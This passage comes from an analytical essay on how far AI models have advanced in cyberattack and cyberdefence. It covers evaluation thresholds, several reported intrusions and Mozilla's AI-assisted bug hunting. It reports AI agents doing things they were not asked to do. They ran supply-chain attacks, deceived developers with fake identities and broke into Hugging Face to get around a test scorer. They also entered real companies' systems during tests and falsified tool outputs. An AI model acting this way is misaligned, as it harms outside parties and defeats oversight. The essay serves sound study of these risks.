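The High threshold mostly concerns scale, since a model could meet it by doing what human attackers already do, in more places. The Critical threshold comes closer to a difference in kind because it covers novel strategies and hardened targets, but it depends heavily on autonomy. The leading states can already find zero-days in hardened systems, so an AI that did so without human help would replace their experts without necessarily reaching anything they couldn't. A model could therefore meet the Critical threshold and still be only moderately capable by the standard of the best human teams.

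OpenAI's explanations also leave the boundary between High and Critical less clear than the labels suggest. In December 2025, ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quoted the company as defining High to include models that can develop working zero-day exploits "against well-defended systems". The Critical definition covers much the same ability, but for exploits of "all severity levels" in "many" systems. No single experiment can show when a model has gone from exploiting some hardened systems to exploiting many.

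OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the launch by the security company Socket, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench and found zero-days on its own. These results came from OpenAI itself, and a perfect score shows only that the test had become too easy.

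Independent support came later, when AISI, according to Constantin, considered its Zero Energy results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. The range fits the second part of the definition well, since the models received a goal and had to work out how to reach it. It can't establish the first part, which concerns many hardened real systems, because it is only one simulated network.

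### Unrequested attacks

Hacking tests normally measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack without permission. In simulations, the model had to complete a security evaluation, and the testers recorded whether it attacked software outside the evaluation, for example through a supply-chain attack. Such an attack compromises software that other people rely on.

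Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Its methods included deceiving software developers with fake identities. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say explicitly that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other systems.

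These figures measure conduct as well as skill. A model can score zero either because it stays within its instructions or because it isn't skilled enough to finish. GPT-5.5 had taken over the whole network in three runs of The Last Ones, so a lack of skill alone can't explain its zero.

Misunderstandings may explain part of Astra's score. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. OpenAI's own tests had ranked Sol and Astra in the opposite order. According to Socket, the company said that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. A model's conduct can evidently vary a great deal between tests.

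The setting also makes the test a weak measure of skill. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so no attack touched a real computer. A simulated developer may be easier to fool than a real one, and a simulated program may accept an exploit that would crash in practice. Astra may also have noticed signs of the simulation and changed its behavior in response. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results.

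The test shows that a model can hack as a means to another goal, which Karnofsky and MIRI assume a superintelligent system would do. But the difference between 6.3 and 29.2 percent is not a reliable measure of hacking ability, because a developer could raise or lower it by training the same model to interpret its instructions differently.

### A jump or steady growth

Progress looks more sudden by some measures than by others. On The Last Ones, the average number of completed steps rose from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with the April version of Mythos Preview, while the number of finished runs rose from zero to three. In a 32-step test, a modest gain in reliability can turn near misses into a first success. The average is the better measure of ability and suggests fairly continuous growth, though finished runs are closer to what a victim would care about.

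The change on Zero Energy was more abrupt, from no successes to success in every completed run. One possible explanation is that every route into the research section required solving the same difficult problem. A model slightly too weak to solve it would fail every time, while a slightly stronger one might always succeed. The other is that the Astra models gained an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked altogether. Researchers could test these explanations by giving Sol ten or a hundred times the budget and measuring how far it got. If it stopped at the same place at every budget, that would be good evidence of a difference in kind for that network.

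Zero Energy's defenses completely stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but failed against both Astra models. For a defender, this is close to what a difference in kind would look like, yet it happened between successive generations of ordinary commercial models. People who expect defenses to fail abruptly as attackers improve can cite it as an example, but it also shows that such failures can happen without superintelligence.

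Weaker attackers may not stay behind for long. AISI found in mid-2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh, quoted in Help Net Security, forecasts that open models will probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. The Decoder notes that open models are further behind on cyber ranges than on narrower tasks, so the delay could be longer for whole intrusions.

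These results are hard to extrapolate to a superintelligent system because the measures have upper limits. GPT-6.2 Astra has already succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy, so a superintelligent attacker could not score higher. Trend lines based on human working time can track a model's progress from 16-minute tasks to 12-hour ones because experts can do both, but they can't include an exploit that no human team could ever write, since it would have no human completion time.

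Attacks could keep getting faster and cheaper after the success rate reaches its limit. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At its median cost, an attacker with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 runs. That would make attacks far more common, but it wouldn't show that a stronger system could enter a network that all 6,000 runs had failed to breach.

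To study that, AISI would need targets that its best models can't break into, and even then the results would be hard to interpret. Zero Energy ran Windows, whose developers have never proved it free of flaws, so an attacker had good reason to keep looking. If every model scored zero against a controller built on seL4, AISI couldn't tell from the score whether the models were too weak or there was no flaw to find.

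## Intrusions by AI systems in the field

In real intrusions, AI systems attack networks that people depend on and that defenders can protect during the attack. Researchers cannot rerun such an attack with a weaker attacker, as they can in a laboratory. The best substitute is to estimate the minimum skill that would have produced the same result.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, and confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions.

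Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a vulnerability, when to use stolen login details and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. If a team supplies only 10 to 20 percent of the effort, ten people can do the work of 50 to 100.

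The methods were ordinary. Claude mostly ran open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the group put its own programming work into connecting these tools to the model. The one vulnerability Anthropic describes was of a well-known type that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Once inside, Claude collected login details and tried them on other systems, as the Equifax attackers had done.

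Claude also made mistakes that slowed the campaign down. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days and notified the affected organizations. It could do so because the attackers were using a model on its servers, where it could watch them. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would have avoided both the monitoring and the bans. The bans may not have ended every intrusion, since Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams.

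The campaign shows that a moderately capable system can save skilled attackers a great deal of labor, but a larger team of human professionals could probably have achieved the same results.

### Six hundred firewalls

In early 2026, AI helped a much weaker attacker break into firewalls. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably after money. Between January 11 and February 18, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day.

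The attacker got in through management pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, and used no vulnerability in the firewalls. The firewalls' settings contained more login details, which let the attacker into the networks behind them. In several organizations, the attacker copied the complete database of account credentials and then targeted the backup servers, which is often a step toward ransomware.

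AI wrote most of the attacker's software and drew up step-by-step plans with expected success rates. AWS gives no figure for how much of the work AI did on its own, but a person was clearly still in charge. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's network and asked how to get into more of it.

The campaign largely failed against better-defended systems. The attacker recorded in notes that services were already patched, network ports were closed and vulnerabilities didn't apply to the target's version of the software. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but when conditions differed from the plan, the attacker couldn't repair a failed exploit or think of another approach. AWS reports that the attacker then moved on to easier targets.

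This case is a good example of an aggressive attacker. AI greatly increased the number of victims but didn't give the attacker a professional's ability to deal with surprises. The attacker gave up on hard targets quickly, so the case doesn't show whether more attempts would have worked. The attacker also used the AI services of early 2026, and a stronger model might have repaired some of the failed exploits.

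Ordinary precautions stopped the attacker at individual targets. AWS says that sharing technical details with other companies reduced the attacker's effectiveness, but it doesn't report that anyone shut down the whole campaign.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and carried out the attack "end to end". The company didn't yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can write working exploits, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

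OpenAI invited METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

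According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one production machine. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to having high-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

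The damage to customers was small by comparison. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

The agents combined exposed login details with new vulnerabilities. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Agents then found flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. One flaw made a server reveal its files, and another let an uploaded dataset run commands. The flaws were new to Hugging Face but belonged to familiar types. The company's timeline describes what followed as a "standard escalation shape", in which the agents explored the network, set up a way to send commands and moved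 on to other systems.

The breach required more skill than the firewall campaign. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the attack very sophisticated. He also points to release notes for JFrog Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to store software packages. The notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. The agents had found several unknown flaws in the program, but the credit alone doesn't establish that they found all eight during the incident. They also used some inventive methods, such as getting a public screenshot service to display stolen data and then reading the data from the image.

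Persistence also mattered a great deal. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents carried out most of the attack. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the discussion.

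Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. This share is a poor measure of the model's skill because it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI was running. One GPT-5.6 agent reproduced the exploit that ran commands on a worker, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked its attempts to go further.

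### Whether the agents needed one another

The breach is the best real example so far of fast AI copies sharing what they learn. Greenblatt reports that one agent designed a malicious dataset and hundreds of others were using the technique within hours. METR adds that the agents' joint projects, which led to the attack, reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

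Although the agents cooperated, the break-in probably didn't need all 700 of them. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to a single agent running the internal model. Other agents had supplied some of the information it used, and many more repeated its work or used the access it had gained.

The attack was not very fast overall, either. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. The count leaves out actions the company couldn't recover, and the average hides bursts of activity. By contrast, Claude reached several operations per second during the GTG-1002 campaign.

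The agents were also bad at judging what they needed. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any ExploitGym task without solving it. They held these answers back because they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they were trying to steal the solutions. On METR's account, hundreds of technically capable agents spent days attacking a company to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. This is far from the flawless long-term planning that MIRI expects of a superintelligent system.

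Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack, and the company intervened to stop it. The last action the company recovered dates from July 13, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. But many of the agents had already stopped early on July 12, when their test runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. We therefore can't tell how much further the agents would have got if they had all kept going.

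OpenAI was slower to respond. Alerts on June 27 and July 5 had led its staff to earlier misbehavior by agents on its own network, and after the first alert, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The company did not find evidence connecting its agents to Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments", but Hugging Face's account suggests that its defenses were less hardened than that phrase implies. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. It has also tightened the controls on its clusters. A competent professional team could probably have carried out a similar intrusion, perhaps more slowly. An attacker who could only guess passwords probably could not have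 found the new flaws, so the breach is evidence of real skill, but not of superhuman ability.

### Real companies entered during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and Anthropic had told them that their environment was simulated. They carried out the intrusions without human direction.

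Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious incident, in which four runs affected a company with the same name as the fictional target. The model took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of packages for the Python programming language. The intended target was the fictional company, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used login details from the scanner to enter more of that company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

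In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It read login details from a page that developers use to find errors, and it used SQL injection, an old technique for inserting commands into a database query. The model stopped the attack on its own after concluding that the target was real.

According to Anthropic, the models relied on basic techniques, such as taking advantage of weak passwords and services that required no login, and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. But Mythos 5 was very persistent. It needed an email address to publish its package, and after several failed attempts to pay for a phone number, it found an email provider that didn't require one. Scanning 9,000 targets to find one careless company is also what an aggressive attacker does.

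*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an article in the cybersecurity publication The Record, reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026. Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies. In most of the incidents involving Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

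These cases show how little skill is needed to breach some targets, but they are weaker evidence of how skilled the models are. Even a superintelligent attacker might try a factory password first if that worked. An earlier model in the Mythos line had already written exploits for Firefox in Anthropic's laboratory tests, so its successor's reliance on simple methods can't be taken as the limit of its ability.

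An agent run by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026 tried deception instead, using fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. Unlike the XZ Utils attacker, it had not spent years gaining trust. One refusal is weak evidence that people can resist such an agent, because it could approach hundreds of other maintainers.

### Attack numbers and new methods

We might expect many more intrusions if AI had already made them much easier. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reported on September 22 that software makers had since issued patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

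Criminals may already have had enough vulnerabilities. A gang with more stolen passwords than it can use gains little from another zero-day, because it still needs people to negotiate ransoms and launder money. Attackers may also need longer than three months to change their methods, or the new attacks may have gone unnoticed. The lack of an observed rise is good evidence that the AI of mid-2026 had not yet overwhelmed ordinary defenses. It is much weaker evidence about what a stronger system could do, or about the risk of a rare attack on an important target, which would hardly change the total.

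A catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 labels for groups or operations, while the GTG-1002 report has one. The difference is a sign of wider misuse, but it can't establish a trend in intrusions, because the later report covers misuse in general and Anthropic may have become better at finding it.

So far, the known cases have added scale and autonomy more than new methods. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's abilities came from "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation". OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, but writes that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Britain's Richard Horne came to a similar view about attacks in general. The Hugging Face attackers and the way they organized themselves were new, but human experts could classify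 the flaws they used.

### What disclosed cases leave out

Investigators often learned of these attacks because the attackers were careless or because the investigators had unusual access. AWS could study the firewall campaign in detail because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's activity because the group was using Claude, but it cannot see how people use other companies' models. A careful group running its own copy of an open-weight model would have avoided both kinds of exposure.

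Victims can't be relied on to notice, either. When Anthropic announced its three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic found the intrusions by reading its own test records, and an outside investigator of an ordinary criminal attack would have no such records to read.

The reports also leave out many failures. AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the 600 the attacker entered. "A handful" of successes among 30 organizations could mean three or six, which would put GTG-1002's success rate at 10 or 20 percent. OpenAI mentions a variety of unsuccessful attempts without giving a total. Without these figures, it is hard to distinguish a skilled attacker from one that tried many times.

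Outside review has been limited. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. There were so many, and they were so long, that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of future incidents to establish which safeguards were active, what conditions the agents involved in the incident worked under, and whether those agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

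The agents' own records can also be wrong. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude claimed successes it hadn't had. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents falsified some tool outputs in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

These cases also show little about the worst damage such attackers could do. GTG-1002 wanted to gather intelligence, and the models under test were trying to complete their tasks. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same access to production machines could have let an attacker delete data or tamper with models that other people download, but nobody knows how much of this damage Hugging Face would have stopped.

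## What defenders have achieved with AI

An AI that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's maintainers. Several groups of defenders have tried this on a large scale. Mozilla, which searched Firefox, has published the most detail.

### Firefox

Mozilla had tried earlier language models, including GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. In early 2026 Anthropic's security researchers searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. They sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The reports included short test cases that triggered the bugs, so engineers could confirm them quickly and began fixing them within hours. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 security-sensitive bugs, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs.

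Mozilla then built its own search system, which *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes. The system gives an AI agent a file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks for a test case that proves it. The agent runs its tests and drops any suspected bug it can't confirm. Many copies of the agent work on different files at once. When Mozilla received an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it could simply swap in the new model. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities the search had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

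Some of the bugs Mozilla fixed that spring had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years. A table with more than 65,535 rows was enough to trigger one of them by overflowing a 16-bit number, but years of fuzzing had missed it.

Not all of the 271 vulnerabilities would let an attacker into a user's computer on their own. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and another to escape the sandbox. Mozilla also rates certain memory errors as high-severity because someone might exploit them with enough effort, and it doesn't normally write exploits to check how dangerous a bug is.

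Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Software makers could not remove every flaw, Mozilla argues, so they tried to make exploits too expensive for anyone without an enormous budget. An attacker could still pay skilled people to search for months and find one flaw that automated tools had missed. If AI makes those flaws cheap to find, defenders can remove them first, and attackers gain less from months of searching. Schneier (2026) agrees, as long as defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

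Mozilla also reported that it had seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and no type of human-found bug that Mythos Preview couldn't find. Its staff have examined the work of the best researchers for years, so this is good evidence about Mythos Preview. Mozilla predicts that future models won't find incomprehensible flaws either, because people design software like Firefox in modules that they can reason about. That prediction is weaker, because although a modular design helps people check what each part should do, Spectre broke assumptions about the processor underneath. Mozilla itself warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human understanding and their bugs may become more complex too.

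### Whether the flaws are running out

Mozilla calls the defects in its software "finite" and expects that defenders can find them all. If so, searches should eventually find fewer defects. The published counts don't show this decline yet, partly because they measure different things.

| Period or release | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Security fixes per month | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026 | Security fixes per month | 60–70 |
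| April 2026 | Security fixes in the month | 423 |
| Firefox 153, July 2026 | Entries in the security advisory | 63 |
| Firefox 159, October 2026 | Entries in the security advisory | 167 |

The July figure may not be the sharp fall it appears to be, because three of the 63 entries in the advisory by Mozilla (2026) are groups of bugs of unstated size. Three such groups in Firefox 150 had contained 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security and explain that Mozilla has since begun to give each of these bugs its own entry. The October figure therefore can't be compared with July's, but it does show that defenders were still finding many vulnerabilities. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), Mozilla's staff reported 102 of the 167 vulnerabilities,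 OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24.

Better evidence came in November from GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI has released only to selected security specialists. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with several generations of leading models. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that the new model still found 81 unknown vulnerabilities and showed that 30 known problems were more serious than previously thought. These are OpenAI's figures, though a Mozilla engineer confirmed that the model had found serious unknown flaws. OpenAI also suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

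Eighty-one is far fewer than 271, but the searches may have differed in cost and coverage, and Firefox's developers had added new code in the meantime. A proper test would run Mythos Preview again with the same budget and count only bugs in code it had already searched. If it found almost none, it would already have found nearly all the flaws it could. If GPT-6 Cyber then found dozens in the same code, finding those flaws would have required a more capable system.

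There is also some evidence that different searchers now find the same flaws more often. When Mozilla changed its bug bounty rules, it cited an increase in duplicate reports and said that outside researchers had sometimes found bugs before its internal tools did. It now reserves seven days for its own tools to find a bug first. More overlap would help defenders, but Mozilla gave no overlap rate, and duplicates would also become more common if people sent in more reports.

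### The AI Cyber Challenge and Project Glasswing

Nobody knows what share of Firefox's flaws AI has found, because the total is unknown. DARPA avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in real open-source programs. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams had to find and repair flaws without human help. Of the 70 planted flaws, the systems together found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The systems in the final also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. The average cost was about $150 per task.

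The percentages combine all seven teams, so no single system did that well. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that experts have missed for years. Still, the contest showed that AI could repair some flaws in addition to finding them, and today's models are much stronger than those of 2025.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so they could find and patch vulnerabilities in their software before attackers had a comparable model. The head start was short, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within weeks.

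Schneier and David Lie think it made sense to start with the largest software makers, but they worry about everyone else. Language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They probably do worse on medical devices, industrial controllers and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could supply the expertise the model lacks, but 50 companies can't do so for every kind of software. Schneier and Lie want funded access for academic researchers and specialists in these fields.

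### The defender's advantages

Software makers can usually read their own source code, while outsiders often have only the compiled machine code. Mozilla lacks this advantage with Firefox because it publishes the source, but it still has private bug reports, testing equipment and developers who know what each part is meant to do. An AI that is good at working out how a program functions from its machine code would also reduce the advantage that makers of closed software get from having the source.

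Defenders can also redesign the system. Researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by changing prototypes, the templates from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Privileged code that uses a template changed by an attacker may do what the attacker wants. Mozilla froze the templates by default instead of repairing each case. Its engineers later found in the logs of their AI searches many attempts to escape this way that the new design had blocked.

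One design change can stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but large changes take a lot of work. Mozilla has moved some of Firefox to Rust, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. It says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code, and Rust would not prevent every kind of flaw anyway.

On a live network, the defender gets many chances to notice an intruder. An intruder who takes 20 steps, with a 10 percent chance of being detected at each, finishes unnoticed about 12 percent of the time. At 1 percent per step, that rises to about 82 percent. These figures assume that the chances of detection are independent and that somebody responds to the alarms. AI may help with the response. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which AISI wrote with the NCSC, also lists better threat detection among AI's main uses for defenders.

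### From a published fix to an installed one

Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if users receive the patch before an attacker can exploit the flaw. Publishing the fix can help the attacker, who can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. The period between publishing a fix and delivering it to users is called the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day that version came out. They told it to look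 for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release. It then worked out for itself which changes fixed security flaws and how to exploit those flaws.

The model succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between September 17 and October 26, 2026. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on the victim's computer, including saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A Russian report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), puts the development time at 12 to 48 hours.

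Mozilla released Firefox 158 and 159 two weeks apart, even after speeding up its releases. An attacker who started on release day and took two days to build an exploit would have up to 12 days to use it, unless an interim update fixed the flaw. The same model failed against Google's Chrome, even though the researchers spent roughly $100,000. So a defender's choices still matter a great deal, although a stronger model might also succeed against Chrome.

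GLM 5.3 relied partly on published fixes, but in every attack it escaped the sandbox by rediscovering a flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it. Months of searching with some of the strongest models had evidently missed at least one serious flaw that a freely available model could find repeatedly.

Mozilla responded with a plan to stagger fixes so that clues to a flaw in the page-handling code and clues to a flaw in the sandbox are not public at the same time (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). It already keeps some tests private until users have the fix, because the tests can reveal how to trigger the flaw. Staggering should make many attacks harder, but it might not have stopped this one, since the model found a way out of the sandbox without using a published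 fix.

Many users remain exposed even after a patch ships. In 2015, Antonio Nappa and colleagues published a study of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular desktop programs, based on five years of data from 8.4 million computers. The median share of vulnerable computers already patched when an exploit appeared was at most 14 percent. Programs that updated themselves did better. Those figures are old, and browsers now update faster, but organizations are still slow to patch, with Verizon reporting a median of 43 days for 2025.

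### The risks of automatic defense

AI could patch software faster if people let it act alone, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. His first reason, as Martin reports, is that attackers get clearer feedback. An attacker knows when an exploit has worked, or when a malicious program has made contact from inside the victim's network, and automated tools do well with such clear signals. A defender who changes a firewall setting often gets no comparable sign that the network has become safer.

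Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed exploit may do nothing, but a bad patch can cut off remote access for an entire company. Chismon writes that board members would see little difference between an attack that took down their systems and a defensive mistake that did the same, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone." A person therefore has to approve risky changes and take responsibility for them.

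His argument applies less to software makers than to the people who run live networks. Mozilla can test a repair on a copy of Firefox, where a mistake harms nobody. Its search system also gets a clear signal, because a test case either triggers the bug or doesn't. This may explain much of its success. Chismon expects defenders to start with low-risk jobs, such as using AI to summarize reports of new threats. For anything riskier, the NCSC suggests considering how far an action's effects would spread, how predictable it is and whether someone can reverse it.

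Schneier and Barath Raghavan draw a similar boundary in their essay on Mythos Preview. They divide systems by whether people can patch them and whether people can verify that a suspected flaw is real. Phones, browsers and major internet services are fairly easy to patch and verify, and AI agents could test and repair them continuously. Schneier and Raghavan would put industrial equipment that nobody can patch behind a strict, regularly updated firewall. In large cloud platforms, thousands of services interact, so a flaw that looks real in the code may be hard to reproduce. For these platforms, they recommend recording what each part does and giving it only the access it needs.

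They expect AI to favor the defense "eventually, probably", after perhaps a few years of constant hacks. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reached a similar view after consulting experts. The Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to benefit in the near term, because AI speeds up reconnaissance and the search for flaws. Checking alarms and installing patches are harder to speed up, because several teams must coordinate and avoid causing new problems. In the longer term, better software design and continuous AI-driven defense could shift the balance toward defenders, if they invest enough.

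The consultation's forecast is a judgment by experts, and the exercise was not meant to produce formal findings. According to the consultation, there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cybersecurity. It compares the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to protect them. Security improved later, partly because major incidents led to new rules, insurance and a larger security profession.

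### Organizations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone contrast trailing-edge organizations, which are slow to install patches, with leading ones such as Google. In 2024, Google had already used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database program before the flawed code was released. They also cite a British government survey in which only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

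Murphy and Stone think this neglect can be a reasonable business decision. Managers may expect that nobody will attack them, or that an attack won't cost much. Customers often bear part of the cost when a company loses their data, so the company has less reason to prevent the loss. Many firms spend more on security only after an intrusion. Others depend on old software that is expensive to replace and that AI doesn't make easy to change.

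Skilled attackers have been scarce partly because some people with the right skills preferred well-paid jobs at technology companies or feared arrest. AI removes part of the protection that this scarcity gave defenders. Murphy and Stone add that a company with lagging security can't catch up just by copying what the best defenders do today. If AI lets attackers write exploits sooner, a patching schedule that was good enough for a bank in 2024 may be too slow for a bakery chain in 2027.

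Software maintainers can fall behind too. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring of 2026, but many important open-source programs have only a few maintainers. GPT-6 Cyber created a lot of work even for the Linux kernel, which has far more. According to Clubic, the model wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, compared with 166 by GPT-5.6 Sol using the same search tool. The exploits would give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. OpenAI reported 304 critical flaws to the kernel's maintainers with proposed fixes, and was still working on the rest.

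### What a superintelligent attacker would change

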